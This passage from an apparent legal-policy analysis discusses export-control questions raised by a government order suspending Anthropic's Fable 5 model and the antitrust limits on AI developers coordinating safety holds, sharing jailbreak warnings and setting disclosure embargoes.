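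Checking nationality is harder in a supply chain. Anthropic may know that a request came from the software firm's account, but not which of the bank's employees or customers typed it. The firm may not know either, and an automated agent may have sent the request. To allow only Americans, every company in the chain would have to check users' nationality and pass the result upstream. None of them had a system for this, so the suspension covered everyone.

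Customers may have duties too. Anthropic's terms forbid them to give anyone access that US law prohibits, and OpenAI's terms make customers solely responsible for their own compliance with trade laws. A customer whose backup cloud kept Fable 5 running after the order could have faced a legal problem, even if the cause was a technical oversight. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for products that might still send requests to the suspended models through another platform, and for settings that automatically adopt a developer's newest model. It also suggested recording when access stopped and which model replaced it.

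It remains unclear whether export rules cover access to a hosted model. The rules were written for goods, software and technical information that someone receives, and a user of a hosted model receives its answers but not the model. In 2009, the Commerce Department advised that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export covered by its rules. A lawyer could argue that access to Fable 5 was a similar service, while the government could reply that the model's answers might contain controlled technical knowledge. The government's argument seems stronger when the answer is a detailed plan of attack than when it is help with an overdraft.

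It is also unclear who counts as a "foreign national." The ordinary deemed-export rule does not apply to U.S. permanent residents, but Greenberg Traurig's account of the June order mentions no such exception. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court appears to have settled these questions. The next developer to receive such an order will probably face the same choice as Anthropic, and suspending the model for everyone will again be the safest legal option.

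### May competitors agree on a hold?

Antitrust law also applies to companies that coordinate a hold, because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

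If the subscribers' only evidence is public statements, their case looks weak. Courts normally want evidence of an agreement, and executives can hold the same opinion without one. The suit could still discourage useful cooperation, because a cautious lawyer may tell a safety team not to call its counterpart at a competitor.

A formal exemption might reassure that lawyer. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about one in November, most of those who answered opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position seems right for most safety holds, because the useful part of the cooperation rarely needs an exemption. A broad exemption could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep selling an expensive model without competition.

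Sharing a warning differs in an important way from agreeing to delay a product. Suppose one developer tells two competitors that a jailbreak works on all their models and sends them the test prompts. Each then decides for itself whether to add a classifier, suspend the model or do nothing. The warning helps all three protect their customers and leaves them free to compete. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies took a similar view of cyber threats, saying that properly designed information sharing between companies was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

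If the three instead agreed that none of them would release its next model before March, their customers might lose a choice. Even with an excellent safety reason, the companies would be restricting what they sell, and a court could ask whether a narrower measure would have worked. A government that wanted such a delay could order it under a clear law, so that competitors would not have to negotiate it.

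An embargo falls between these cases. The companies agree on when to publish information about a flaw, which usually leaves them free to sell their products. The agreement becomes riskier if it makes the first company to finish a repair wait for its competitors, because that company's customers stay exposed while it waits. A fixed end date, an outside coordinator and the right to leave would make the agreement easier to defend. The companies should also avoid discussing prices and launch plans. For example, one developer can tell another that a jailbreak is serious and that its own classifier will be ready on Thursday, without asking when the other will release its next model.
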